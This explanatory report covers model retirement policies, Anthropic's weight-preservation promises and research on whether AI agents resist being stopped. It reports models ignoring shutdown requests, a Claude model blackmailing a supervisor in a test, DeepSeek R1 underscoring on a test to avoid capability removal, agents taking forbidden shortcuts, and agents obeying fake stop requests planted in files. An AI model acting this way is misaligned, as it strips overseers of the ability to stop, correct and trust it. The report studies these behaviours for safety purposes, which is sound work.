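The invoice agent's owner can decide when to stop a run, but not how long the provider keeps offering the model. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two months. From 30 November, agents on Anthropic's own platforms could no longer use the model, even if they had not finished their work.

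People who hold the fourth view want providers to announce a replacement well ahead, help customers move and keep the old model's weights. Customers plainly benefit from this. A more speculative claim is that the model benefits too, or at least that it will resist replacement less if the replacement isn't final.

### How a provider withdraws a model

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets out four stages: active, legacy, deprecated and retired. An active model has full support and may become legacy, after which it gets no more updates. When Anthropic deprecates a model, it sets a retirement date and recommends a replacement. OpenAI and Google Cloud follow much the same sequence but give different amounts of notice. The Google column shows its policy as of May 2026.

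| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | Active, legacy, deprecated, retired | Active, deprecated, shutdown | Stable, retired |
| Minimum notice | 60 days for publicly released models | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised and image models, as little as two weeks for previews | No fixed period; Google announces the date once the next stable version is out |
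| Stated exceptions | None | Safety or compliance concerns | None |
| Last warnings | Email to customers using the model on Anthropic's own API | Email, plus a shutdown date that software can look up | New access closes one month before retirement |
| After the end | Requests return a "not found" error (404) | The standard API refuses requests; some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity | Requests typically return a 404 error |

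Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model. It gave Claude 2 users six months in 2025, but has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025. It partly makes up for this by listing an earliest possible retirement date for each active model. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, that date is a year later.

OpenAI promises more notice but doesn't always seem to give it. On 14 October 2026, it announced that the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, but the models appear to be generally available, and OpenAI promises six months for those. A user on the OpenAI Developer Community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI may be relying on its exception for safety or compliance, but it lists the dates without giving a reason.

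#### What this means for a 30-day job

Sixty days' notice is enough for the invoice agent if the company checks the model's status before starting the job. A 30-day job that began the day before Anthropic's announcement about Sonnet 4.5 would have finished a month before the model's retirement. But if the company had started the job on 10 November without checking, the agent would have lost its model on day 21, even though the date had been public for six weeks. With a preview model on two weeks' notice, the company could lose the model halfway through the job even if it had checked.

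Many harnesses retry failed requests because most failures are temporary, such as those caused by an overloaded server. A 404 error for a retired model is permanent, and a harness that treats it as temporary will keep retrying while suppliers wait for replies. The harness should instead stop taking on new invoices, save its records and alert the finance manager.

Some customers never see an error, because they request the model by an alias, a name that the provider can point to a newer version. Google Cloud's auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable version. This is convenient for a chatbot, but it could change the model behind the invoice agent on day 12 without anybody at the company noticing. A month-long job should therefore use a fixed version.

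The retirement date can also depend on where the customer bought access. Anthropic's dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the version of Claude that Google manages, because Amazon and Google set their own schedules. Dates can differ even between Google's own platforms. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user pointed out that one Google page gave October 2026 for that model while another listed no date.

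Customers can't always use the recommended replacement. The developer of a family wellness app wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* that the app's data had to stay in Canada, while the newer Gemini models appeared to run only in American, European or global locations. More notice would help this developer only if Google used the time to offer a suitable model in Canada.

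Providers also retire hosted agents, which include a harness and tools as well as a model. Google set 5 October 2026 as the shutdown date for one version of its Antigravity agent. The new version has a different tool for listing directories, so customers had to rewrite any instructions that named the old tool.

### A withdrawal in one evening

Notice periods cover only planned retirements. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without notice in June 2026, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the ban in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

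According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. IsDown, a site that collects outage notices, lists Anthropic's suspension notice at 00:50 UTC (8:50 pm Eastern), so customers lost both models about three and a half hours after the order.

9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* quotes a message from Claude's official X account about how the withdrawal would affect users. In Anthropic's own products, existing Fable 5 sessions would end with an error, and new ones would use the customer's default model or Claude Opus 4.8. Software that called Fable 5 through the developer platform would also get an error. Anthropic didn't say in the message whether customers could later resume the ended sessions, so a cautious operator would have assumed that only work saved elsewhere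 was safe.

Other companies responded to the withdrawal in different ways. Amazon Web Services revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, but left the other Claude models available. The software company Notion switched customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026).

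Notion's approach is probably better for a chatbot or a note-taking assistant. For the invoice agent, an error seems safer. The agent would stop paying and some replies would be late, but an automatic switch would give the bank key to a model that nobody had tested on the job. Greenberg Traurig also advises companies to check their internal policies and customer commitments before moving work to another model, and to record which substitute they used and when.

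#### How access returned

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

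On 26 June, the government approved returning Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again on its own platforms the next day. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited longer. Notion's incident lasted 18 days and 19 hours.

The service returned slightly different. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. An agent that resumed on Fable 5 in July could therefore get some answers from another model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance within days.

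Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only three days after its general release, so few customers can have had much unfinished work on it. The same government order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would have done far more damage. No notice policy can prevent this. Anthropic now lists 9 June 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5, but another government order could force it to withdraw the model sooner. The checkpoints and logs described in the second view protect customers better because they work without warning.

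The fast withdrawal is also mildly reassuring for people who hold the first view, because it shows that a provider that controls access to a model can take it away from customers worldwide in an evening. OpenAI needed ten days in July to find and shut down the last version of its research model, but that involved tracing internal uses it had lost track of.

### What users lost with GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the same time but restored it after users objected. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

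Developers got more time, about three months according to VentureBeat, to move away from GPT-4o in the API. On 17 February, OpenAI removed the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest", which had given developers the version that ChatGPT used. Older dated versions remained, but the newest was from November 2024, and OpenAI had not released a dated copy of the later version. A user who missed the GPT-4o of 2025 therefore couldn't get it back by paying for the API.

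The people who objected organised under #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 original posts on X from August 2025 to March 2026 and had a language model sort them by theme, reason and demand. Besides discussing access, users described what they had built up through long use, doubted that the new models were adequate replacements and questioned how OpenAI had made its decisions. Wu concludes that a newer version of a model doesn't necessarily replace the old one for its users.

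A smaller study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts, or about 27%. Press coverage often focused on these users, but many of the other complaints were practical. One person had used GPT-4o as a "partner in my creative business", and paying customers objected to losing the right to choose their own tools.

These posts come from people who cared enough to use a campaign's hashtag, so they show what upset users but not how many were upset. They are still good evidence that withdrawing a model can harm people even when its successor is more capable. They also suggest that OpenAI gave the longer notice to the wrong group. Developers, who could test a replacement methodically, got three months, while the people who talked to GPT-4o every day got two weeks.

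Keeping the model would have had drawbacks too. In April 2025, OpenAI had to undo an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and it later presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its deprecation. If so, a model could delay its own retirement without planning to, because its users would campaign for it. The restoration in August 2025 suggests that such campaigns can delay a retirement, at least for six months.

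### Anthropic's promises to its models

Anthropic went further than giving customers notice in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025. It promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers any model Anthropic uses heavily internally from that date on.

Anthropic also promises that when it deprecates a model, it will interview the model about its development and use, and record any preferences the model has about future models. It will keep the transcripts with the model's weights, but it does not promise to act on the preferences.

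The company gives four reasons:

- Some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.
- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers need old models for comparison.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

The first reason draws on fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 learned that it would be taken offline. The model argued for its continued existence, especially if its successor didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but turned to harmful ones when the scenario left it no others. Anthropic says that part of the answer is to train models to respond better to such news. It also wants to retire models in ways they are less likely to find concerning.

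Anthropic still retires its models because the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number served. Storing weights is cheap, however, so the company can bring retired models back later.

#### Claude Opus 3 and the models after it

Anthropic tried out the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were generally neutral about its retirement and included requests to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who had grown attached to a model. Anthropic responded by writing a standard protocol and publishing a support page.

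Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes two unusual steps Anthropic took. The company kept the model available to all paying users of its chat service and, by request, to developers. After Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", Anthropic also suggested a blog and gave the model a newsletter. Opus 3 was to write a weekly essay for at least three months. Anthropic's staff would review the essays, rarely veto one, and post them unedited.

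In the interview, Opus 3 said it was "at peace with my own retirement" and hoped that its "spark" would endure in later models. It is hard to know how much weight to give these remarks. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's answers can depend on the context, whether it believes the interview is genuine and how much it trusts the company. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* was more sceptical of the exercise.

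Opus 3 was an exception. Anthropic chose it because many users and researchers were fond of it, and did not promise to do the same for other models. It has since retired seven more:

| Model | Retired in 2026 | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February | 114 days |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 19 February | 62 days |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 20 April | 60 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June | 62 days |
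| Claude Opus 4 | 15 June | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November | 61 days |

They include Opus 4, whose behaviour in tests Anthropic had cited as a reason for its commitments. *Model deprecations* lists all seven as retired but doesn't mention interviews or continued access. It doesn't mention the arrangements for Opus 3 either, so Anthropic may well have held the interviews without announcing them there. If Anthropic published the reports, or at least a list of completed interviews, outsiders could check that it is keeping this promise.

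### Would preservation make a model less likely to resist?

The argument for preservation is that a model that values its own existence has a lot to lose if replacement means permanent deletion. If the company stores the weights and might run them again, the model has less to lose and so less reason to interfere with its replacement.

But an agent that cares only about its task gains nothing from this, because storing its weights doesn't get invoices paid. Preservation also makes no difference to an ordinary stop, since the finance manager can end the invoice agent's run without affecting the weights.

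Take the agent from the third view's opening example, which expects 100 units of value if it carries on and 20 if somebody stops it, and can prevent the stop at a cost of 5. Suppose the stop is now a replacement, and 30 of the 80 units at stake come from the deletion of its weights and 50 from its unfinished work. If the agent believes a promise to keep the weights with probability q, it expects to lose 80 − 30q. It prevents the replacement whenever the chance of one is above

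5/(80 − 30q).

With no promise, the threshold is 6.25%. It rises to 7.7% if the agent half believes the promise and to 10% if it fully believes it. For an agent like this one, a good handoff raises the threshold more than storage does. If the company deletes the weights but the agent expects its successor to complete nine-tenths of the unfinished work, that saves 45 units and the threshold rises to 14.3%.

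Opus 4's behaviour in the tests also supports this. It objected most to a successor with different values, which suggests that it cared about what would happen after its replacement as well as about its own survival. Keeping its weights wouldn't address the first concern. The interviews come closer to addressing it because they include questions about future models, but Anthropic hasn't promised to act on the answers.

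#### Believing the promise

A model can't easily check whether a company will keep the model's weights. It may have read about a promise to do so in its training data or in a prompt, but a tester can also put a false promise in a prompt. Anthropic's promise also applies only for as long as the company exists.

It would help if companies kept a record of honoring their promises to models, since later models will probably learn from their training data how companies treated earlier ones. This is perhaps the best argument for what Anthropic did with Opus 3. It is also a reason not to make false promises in tests, though researchers can't study how models behave under threat without inventing some threats.

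#### Rewarding resistance

In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom thinks Anthropic's four reasons together make a considerable case, but he rejects the one about resistance. He argues that if people have to adopt a policy because an AI might otherwise do something dangerous, they should not have developed and deployed that AI.

This is a convincing objection to relying on preservation for safety. It is a weaker objection to using preservation as an extra precaution, because a company can refuse to release a model that resists and still store the weights of the models it releases.

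Whether preservation rewards resistance depends on which models get it. If a company kept the weights only of models that resisted replacement, it would teach later models to resist. Anthropic keeps the weights of every public model, so a model gains nothing extra by resisting. But the company has said publicly that bad behaviour in tests was one of its reasons for doing this, and a later model could conclude that one generation's resistance won better terms for the next. Continued access raises a different worry because Anthropic gave it to a model that people liked, and the experience with GPT-4o suggests that rewarding models for being liked may not be entirely safe.

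Researchers also disagree about what counts as resistance. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines resisting shutdown to include a model's requests for backups, copies or archives of itself. By that definition, a model that asked for preservation in its retirement interview would be misbehaving, even though Anthropic holds these interviews to find out what models want.

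Haggstrom's other objection is that a company might need to delete a dangerous model. If it discovers after release that a model can help people build biological weapons, it might have to delete the weights because somebody could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. He thinks this is plausible enough that Anthropic shouldn't have made the commitment. A simpler remedy would be to add an explicit exception for such cases, which the published commitment lacks. However, investigators would want the weights, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve them after a serious incident. Offline storage under tight security seems a reasonable compromise for all but the worst cases.

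#### The nearest experiment

Experiments could show whether preservation changes what models do. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, came close to testing this. They asked models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement, with the same scores both times. A model showed bias if it opposed the change when it was the system in use but supported it when it was the proposed replacement.

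The bias shrank but did not disappear when the researchers presented the successor as a continuation of the current model, and it grew when they presented the two systems as competitors. The models' answers therefore depended partly on whether something of the old system would continue.

This gives the fourth view some support, but the experiment varied the successor's identity, not what happened to the old weights. A model may also see a continuation of itself as a less risky upgrade than an unfamiliar system, so it could accept the continuation more readily without caring about its own survival. The models were also only giving advice and could not prevent the replacement.

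A direct test would put a model with real tools in the same replacement scenario several times, varying whether the company deletes the weights, stores them, or stores them and offers some proof. The researchers would also need to vary whether the successor finishes the work, since a task-driven agent should respond to that and not to storage. The test can find a difference only if the model resists at least some of the time when nobody promises it anything.

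## Do current models resist being stopped, and do clear instructions cure it?

Some current models keep working after an explicit request to stop, though the best models almost never do. Clear instructions greatly reduce the problem but don't always remove it. Researchers disagree more about what the failures mean than about these findings.

Suppose the finance manager tells the invoice agent to stop, and it pays three more suppliers. It may have a drive to continue, either because it values its own operation or because it cares only about getting the invoices paid. Or it may be confused about which instruction takes priority, because the company told it to pay 900 invoices and then told it to stop. A clearer instruction should fix the confusion, but it might not stop an agent that understands the request and prefers to finish.

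### The experiments of 2025

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested 13 models on a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

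The researchers had told those models to solve the problems but had not told them to accept a shutdown. When they added an instruction to the user's message to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task reduced Grok 4's resistance to 67%. It fell to 2% only when the researchers stated that shutdown had priority over every other instruction. Thorstad, who doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from such results, points out that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4.

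Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic used more dramatic scenarios. In the best known, a Claude model read a fictional company's emails and learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It blackmailed the supervisor. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note that Lynch and colleagues saw self-preserving behaviour across 16 models, but they identify two problems with the design. Some models reasoned about the company's interests instead of their own, and the scenarios gave the model no harmless way to protect its goal. A model in that position may be treating the scenario as a puzzle and giving the answer it thinks is intended. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, not that the danger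 is unlikely.

Potter and colleagues (2026) studied whether models protect other models from shutdown. A simple survival instinct couldn't explain such behaviour, because a model gains no running time for itself by protecting another. But *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) classifies this work as a stress test framed around peers rather than a test of ordinary work. Presenting another AI as a peer may itself suggest to the model that it should be loyal.

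### What clearer instructions changed

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, describes a rebuilt version of the Palisade test. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem and so let the shutdown happen.

| What the researchers told the model | Compliance |
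|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but comply if a shutdown message arrives | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and this is how to let it happen | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | 100% |
| Solve the problems (the shutdown message arrives only after the model submits its answers) | 100% |

The 93% in the first row overstates how often the model sabotaged the shutdown, because the strict measure also counts as failures the many runs in which it tried to save its work or submit its answers early. The last two rows are the strongest evidence against a wish to survive, which should have been visible when the model faced deletion, or when it had finished its work and had no other reason to carry on.

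OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 of their runs under the clearest instructions. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small outside replication in which o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompts and in none of 100 runs with DeepMind's.

This is good evidence that confusion explained most of the resistance in these three models. The question remains open for Grok 4, whose resistance had been the hardest to reduce, because DeepMind didn't test it. How well clear instructions work also depends on their exact wording. In DeepMind's environment, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's, and an operator usually can't run 1,000 trials to find out which wording is clear enough.

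Readers of the DeepMind post raised a more basic objection, that the instruction behind the 84% wasn't very ambiguous. One compared the model to somebody who agrees to give up their pen during a quiz and then hides it. Another argued that a model may well work out that a shutdown would spoil its task but still give more weight to an explicit order. Clear orders would then hide the reasoning without removing it. A defender of the analysis replied that a line in the prompt can overrule reasoning about a task the user has just set, which makes such reasoning much less worrying than a goal the model carries from one job to the next.

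That reply is persuasive for a short session. On a month-long job, however, the harness may have trimmed the line from the context by day 12. A rule that stop requests take priority therefore belongs in the fixed instructions that the harness sends with every request.

Confusion has explained other alarming results. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test along with a document saying that models scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have some of their abilities removed. The model scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could get nearly everything right. Its reasoning showed that it often thought the researchers wanted a low score, even though its behavior looked like self-preservation. When the researchers made their intentions clearer, it scored 50% or less in only about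 4% of runs.

### When the rules are clear and models break them

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to rule out such confusion in advance. They gave ten models seven computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy usually forbade. In one job, the agent had to submit its analyses before its machine went out of service, and the shortcut was to interfere with the shutdown. Other jobs involved budgets or access to computing, so the results concern rule-breaking in general, not just resistance to shutdown.

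The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did it. The researchers then changed one condition at a time. When they blocked the official procedure, the number of shortcuts rose from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. Models took a permitted shortcut less often when it was useless for the task.

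In most of these cases, the model seems to have broken a rule because it couldn't finish its task otherwise, not because it was confused. The researchers judged that it was taking a shortcut for the sake of its task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 69 of those it had already opened the relevant policy or another document stating the limits, and in 74 it had tried the official procedure first. Clear reminders still helped. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models and a blocked procedure, a policy reminder cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

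In the role-reversal test by Migliarini and colleagues, the model has no unfinished task and only gives advice about a replacement. It answers as either the system in use or the proposed replacement. Among 23 models, the rate of favouring whichever side they were on ranged from 3.5% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. When models judged as outsiders, their verdicts were closer to those given as the replacement than to those given as the system in use, which suggests that the distortion came mainly from the system facing removal.

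An instruction to accept replacement lowered the rate in one Qwen model from 76.6% to 32.1%. In a version that reasons at length before answering, the rate fell from 33.2% to 3.2%. The first result is probably the best evidence that resistance has causes beyond confusion and unfinished work. But the prompt had assigned the model a side, which it may have argued as a lawyer would. A low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement either. In a version of the test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any challenger, including some with weaker scores.

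### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published rules cover what a model should do when its task conflicts with being shut down. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to pursue self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals in themselves. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine the ability of those legitimately in charge to correct, retrain or shut it down, though it may object openly.

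Such rules settle which instruction takes priority, but they don't help an agent in the middle of a job work out whether a message really comes from the person in charge. An agent that reads hundreds of suppliers' emails has good reason to check.

### ShutdownMod

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cuts off a recording of an agent at work, inserts a stop request and tests how a model responds. Since any recording will do, researchers can keep making new tests that weren't in models' training data.

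The recordings come from SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs) and SWE-chat (real sessions between developers and a coding agent). The researchers took 50 tasks or sessions from each and gave seven models six kinds of stop request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

#### Signed stop requests

A signed request lets the agent check who sent it:

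1. The operator's side holds a private key, which produces signatures, and a matching public key, which checks them.
2. The agent's instructions include a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the public key.
3. The signature covers the text of the request, the task it applies to and the time. If somebody alters the text or copies the message to another task, the check fails.
4. The agent can ask a controller outside its workspace to check the signature. It then stops, postpones or refuses.

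Checking the request is optional, so an agent can also stop at once. The researchers counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed stopping, refused or carried on working. Overall, responses were non-compliant in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests in which agents could not verify the request, and planted fake requests in data that the agents read while working.

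| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no verification | Planted requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
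| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Verification helped less than the table suggests. Some replies neither stop nor do any work, often because the model got the format wrong, and the researchers counted these as non-compliant only in the tests without verification. If every failure to stop counts in both sets, verification cut the failure rate by about half, from about 17% to 9.7% on Terminal-Bench and from 6.6% to 3.2% on SWE-bench. DeepSeek did worse on Terminal-Bench with verification, failing to stop in 28.5% of tests compared with 6.7% without it. The extra procedure may have confused it.

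#### Six ways to ask

The wording of the request mattered as well. The first three columns of figures show non-compliance with verification.

| Request | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop now, please" | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 23.7% |
| A human overseer orders an emergency halt | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| A production failure needs the agent's resources | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% | 18.3% |
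| A scheduler issues a shutdown signal | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% | 22.5% |
| The team has cancelled the task | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| The agent has used 95% of its token budget | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% | 31.1% |

All six told the agent to stop, but some models treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry. Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In all three settings with verification, agents disobeyed least when the task was cancelled. They may have cared about finishing, and a cancelled task left them nothing to finish. Or they may have been confused by conflicting instructions, and cancelling the task removed the conflict.

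In the unverified column, a message that names a human overseer or cancels the task works much better than a polite "stop" or an automatic warning. The finance manager can use this result, but the requests differ in several ways at once, so nobody can yet say which phrase caused the difference.

#### Refusing a request the agent has verified

Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't stop. These cases made up 60.8% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. The SWE-chat share is high mainly because agents there usually checked the signature. They failed to comply with only about 1% of the requests they verified.

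In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Confusion about who was asking is unlikely to explain this. But about four-fifths of the verified refusals on SWE-chat were postponements, and some models seem to have chosen that command by mistake. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of direct stop requests on SWE-chat, by far the highest rate of any model there. Nearly half of all non-compliant responses to that request agreed to stop but used the command for postponing.

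#### The reasons models gave

The researchers had another AI model sort the non-compliant responses by the reason given. In 26% to 34% of them, depending on the setting, the agent put the task first or argued that the work was nearly done. Since non-compliance was rare, this happened in 0.2% to 1% of all requests. The agent doubted that the request was genuine in 39% of non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, 21% on SWE-chat and 8% on SWE-bench. On SWE-bench, it gave no reason in just over half of them.

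Refusal rates also varied with the timing of the request. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% for requests early in the recording to 2.9% for those near the end, largely because it stopped treating them as suspicious. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%, and across all models, claims that the work was nearly finished became more common. Because a software fix has no value unless someone submits it, a coding agent may have most to gain from ignoring a request just before the end. The invoice agent, by contrast, has less to lose from a stop as the month goes on.

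These results don't rule out that models value their own survival. The classifier answered eight questions about each response, none of which was whether the model wanted to keep running. It would probably have put a response that gave this reason under "other", which made up 5% to 12% of the total. A model's stated reason may also differ from what caused its behaviour.

#### Obeying a request from the wrong source

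An agent can also fail by stopping when it shouldn't. The researchers planted the text of the human overseer's emergency halt in spreadsheets, code files and database results. An agent should treat such text as data, because anyone who can edit the file could have written it. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in one.

Without verification, models tended either to obey fake stop requests or to ignore real ones. Gemini obeyed nearly all real requests and most fake ones. Qwen obeyed no fake requests but ignored almost half the real ones on Terminal-Bench. If a model like Gemini handled a company's payments, a supplier in a dispute with the company could email it a fake emergency halt, and the company would then pay its other suppliers late.

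The study doesn't show that signatures solve this, though they should. The planted requests couldn't be checked, and the signed requests in the main tests were all genuine, so a model that stops whenever anyone asks would have earned a perfect score in those tests. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped in at least 98% of them but checked the signature in only 7% to 23%, so a forged request might well have stopped it too. Fable 5 checked in 83% to 100%, which is better behaviour for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

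A harness that can check a signature can also end the run itself. The company would ask the agent to stop mainly so that the agent can record a half-sent batch during the grace period. If the agent doesn't stop, the company can force it to.

ShutdownMod has other limits that matter for long jobs. It tests only the response to a request that has already arrived, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending one would count as fully compliant. Some of the recordings are of real work, but only software work, and the researchers blocked the models' commands instead of interrupting a running agent. The low rates for the best models are encouraging, but nobody has measured them many days into a job with money at stake.

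### Do models know that they are in a test?

A model that recognises a test may resist shutdown more or less than it otherwise would. In the DeepMind experiment, recognising the test may have increased resistance. In 33% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply under the original instructions, its output included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Among the rarer failures after a warning to comply, the share was 89%. A researcher compared the situation to an escape room, where players would assume that an announcement about ending the game early was part of the puzzle.

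In other tests, a model may look safer because it recognizes that it is being tested. When Migliarini and colleagues told the reasoning version of Qwen that it was in an evaluation, its bias fell from 33.2% to 19.7%. The version without extended reasoning showed no such drop. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that the model recognized the test in only 11 of 1,680 runs, and in ten of those it followed the rules. But they could count only runs in which the model wrote down its suspicions.

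Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models judge, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Transcripts from the two benchmarks scored above 0.9 even before the stop request. The SWE-chat sessions scored 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, so the request looked like a test even in a realistic recorded session. However, the judges gave ordinary transcripts from real use an average of 0.81, which means they rated the SWE-chat tests about as natural as real work. The tested models may still have detected signs of a test that the judges missed.

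The safest response is to collect evidence from real stops. A company that pauses its agents every week for maintenance could log how each one reacts. The agents would have little reason to suspect a test, and good checkpoints would keep them from losing much work.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results if researchers change one part of a test and leave the rest alone.

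| Change to the test | A confused agent | An agent that wants to finish the task | An agent that wants to keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers state that a stop request comes first | Stops resisting | May still resist | May still resist |
| The request arrives after the task is complete | Stops resisting | Stops resisting | Still resists |
| Another agent will finish the task | Little change | Resists less | Little change |
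| Shutdown includes deletion of the weights | Little change | Little change | Resists more |

Confusion best explains the DeepMind results, the drop in failures once agents could verify a request, and the cases where models agreed to stop but chose the wrong command. A drive to finish the task explains the shortcuts that models took when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official procedure. It also explains some of the refusals after verification. So far, few results are hard to explain without a drive to keep running for its own sake. The bias that Migliarini and colleagues found is the main candidate, but role-play could also explain it.

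An agent that resists being stopped only to finish its task can still be dangerous, because most long-running agents have an unfinished task whenever somebody stops them. If the invoice agent ignores the manager, it hardly matters to the company whether the agent is trying to preserve itself or finish the invoices. The motive matters more when the company chooses between improving the handoff and relying on a promise to keep the weights.

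A decisive experiment would use signed requests, state plainly that they take priority, and vary the other three conditions in the table independently, giving eight combinations. It would need many runs because the best models now rarely refuse. To distinguish a 1% refusal rate from a 2% rate with reasonable confidence, researchers need about 2,300 independent tests in each condition, and more if they reuse the same tasks.

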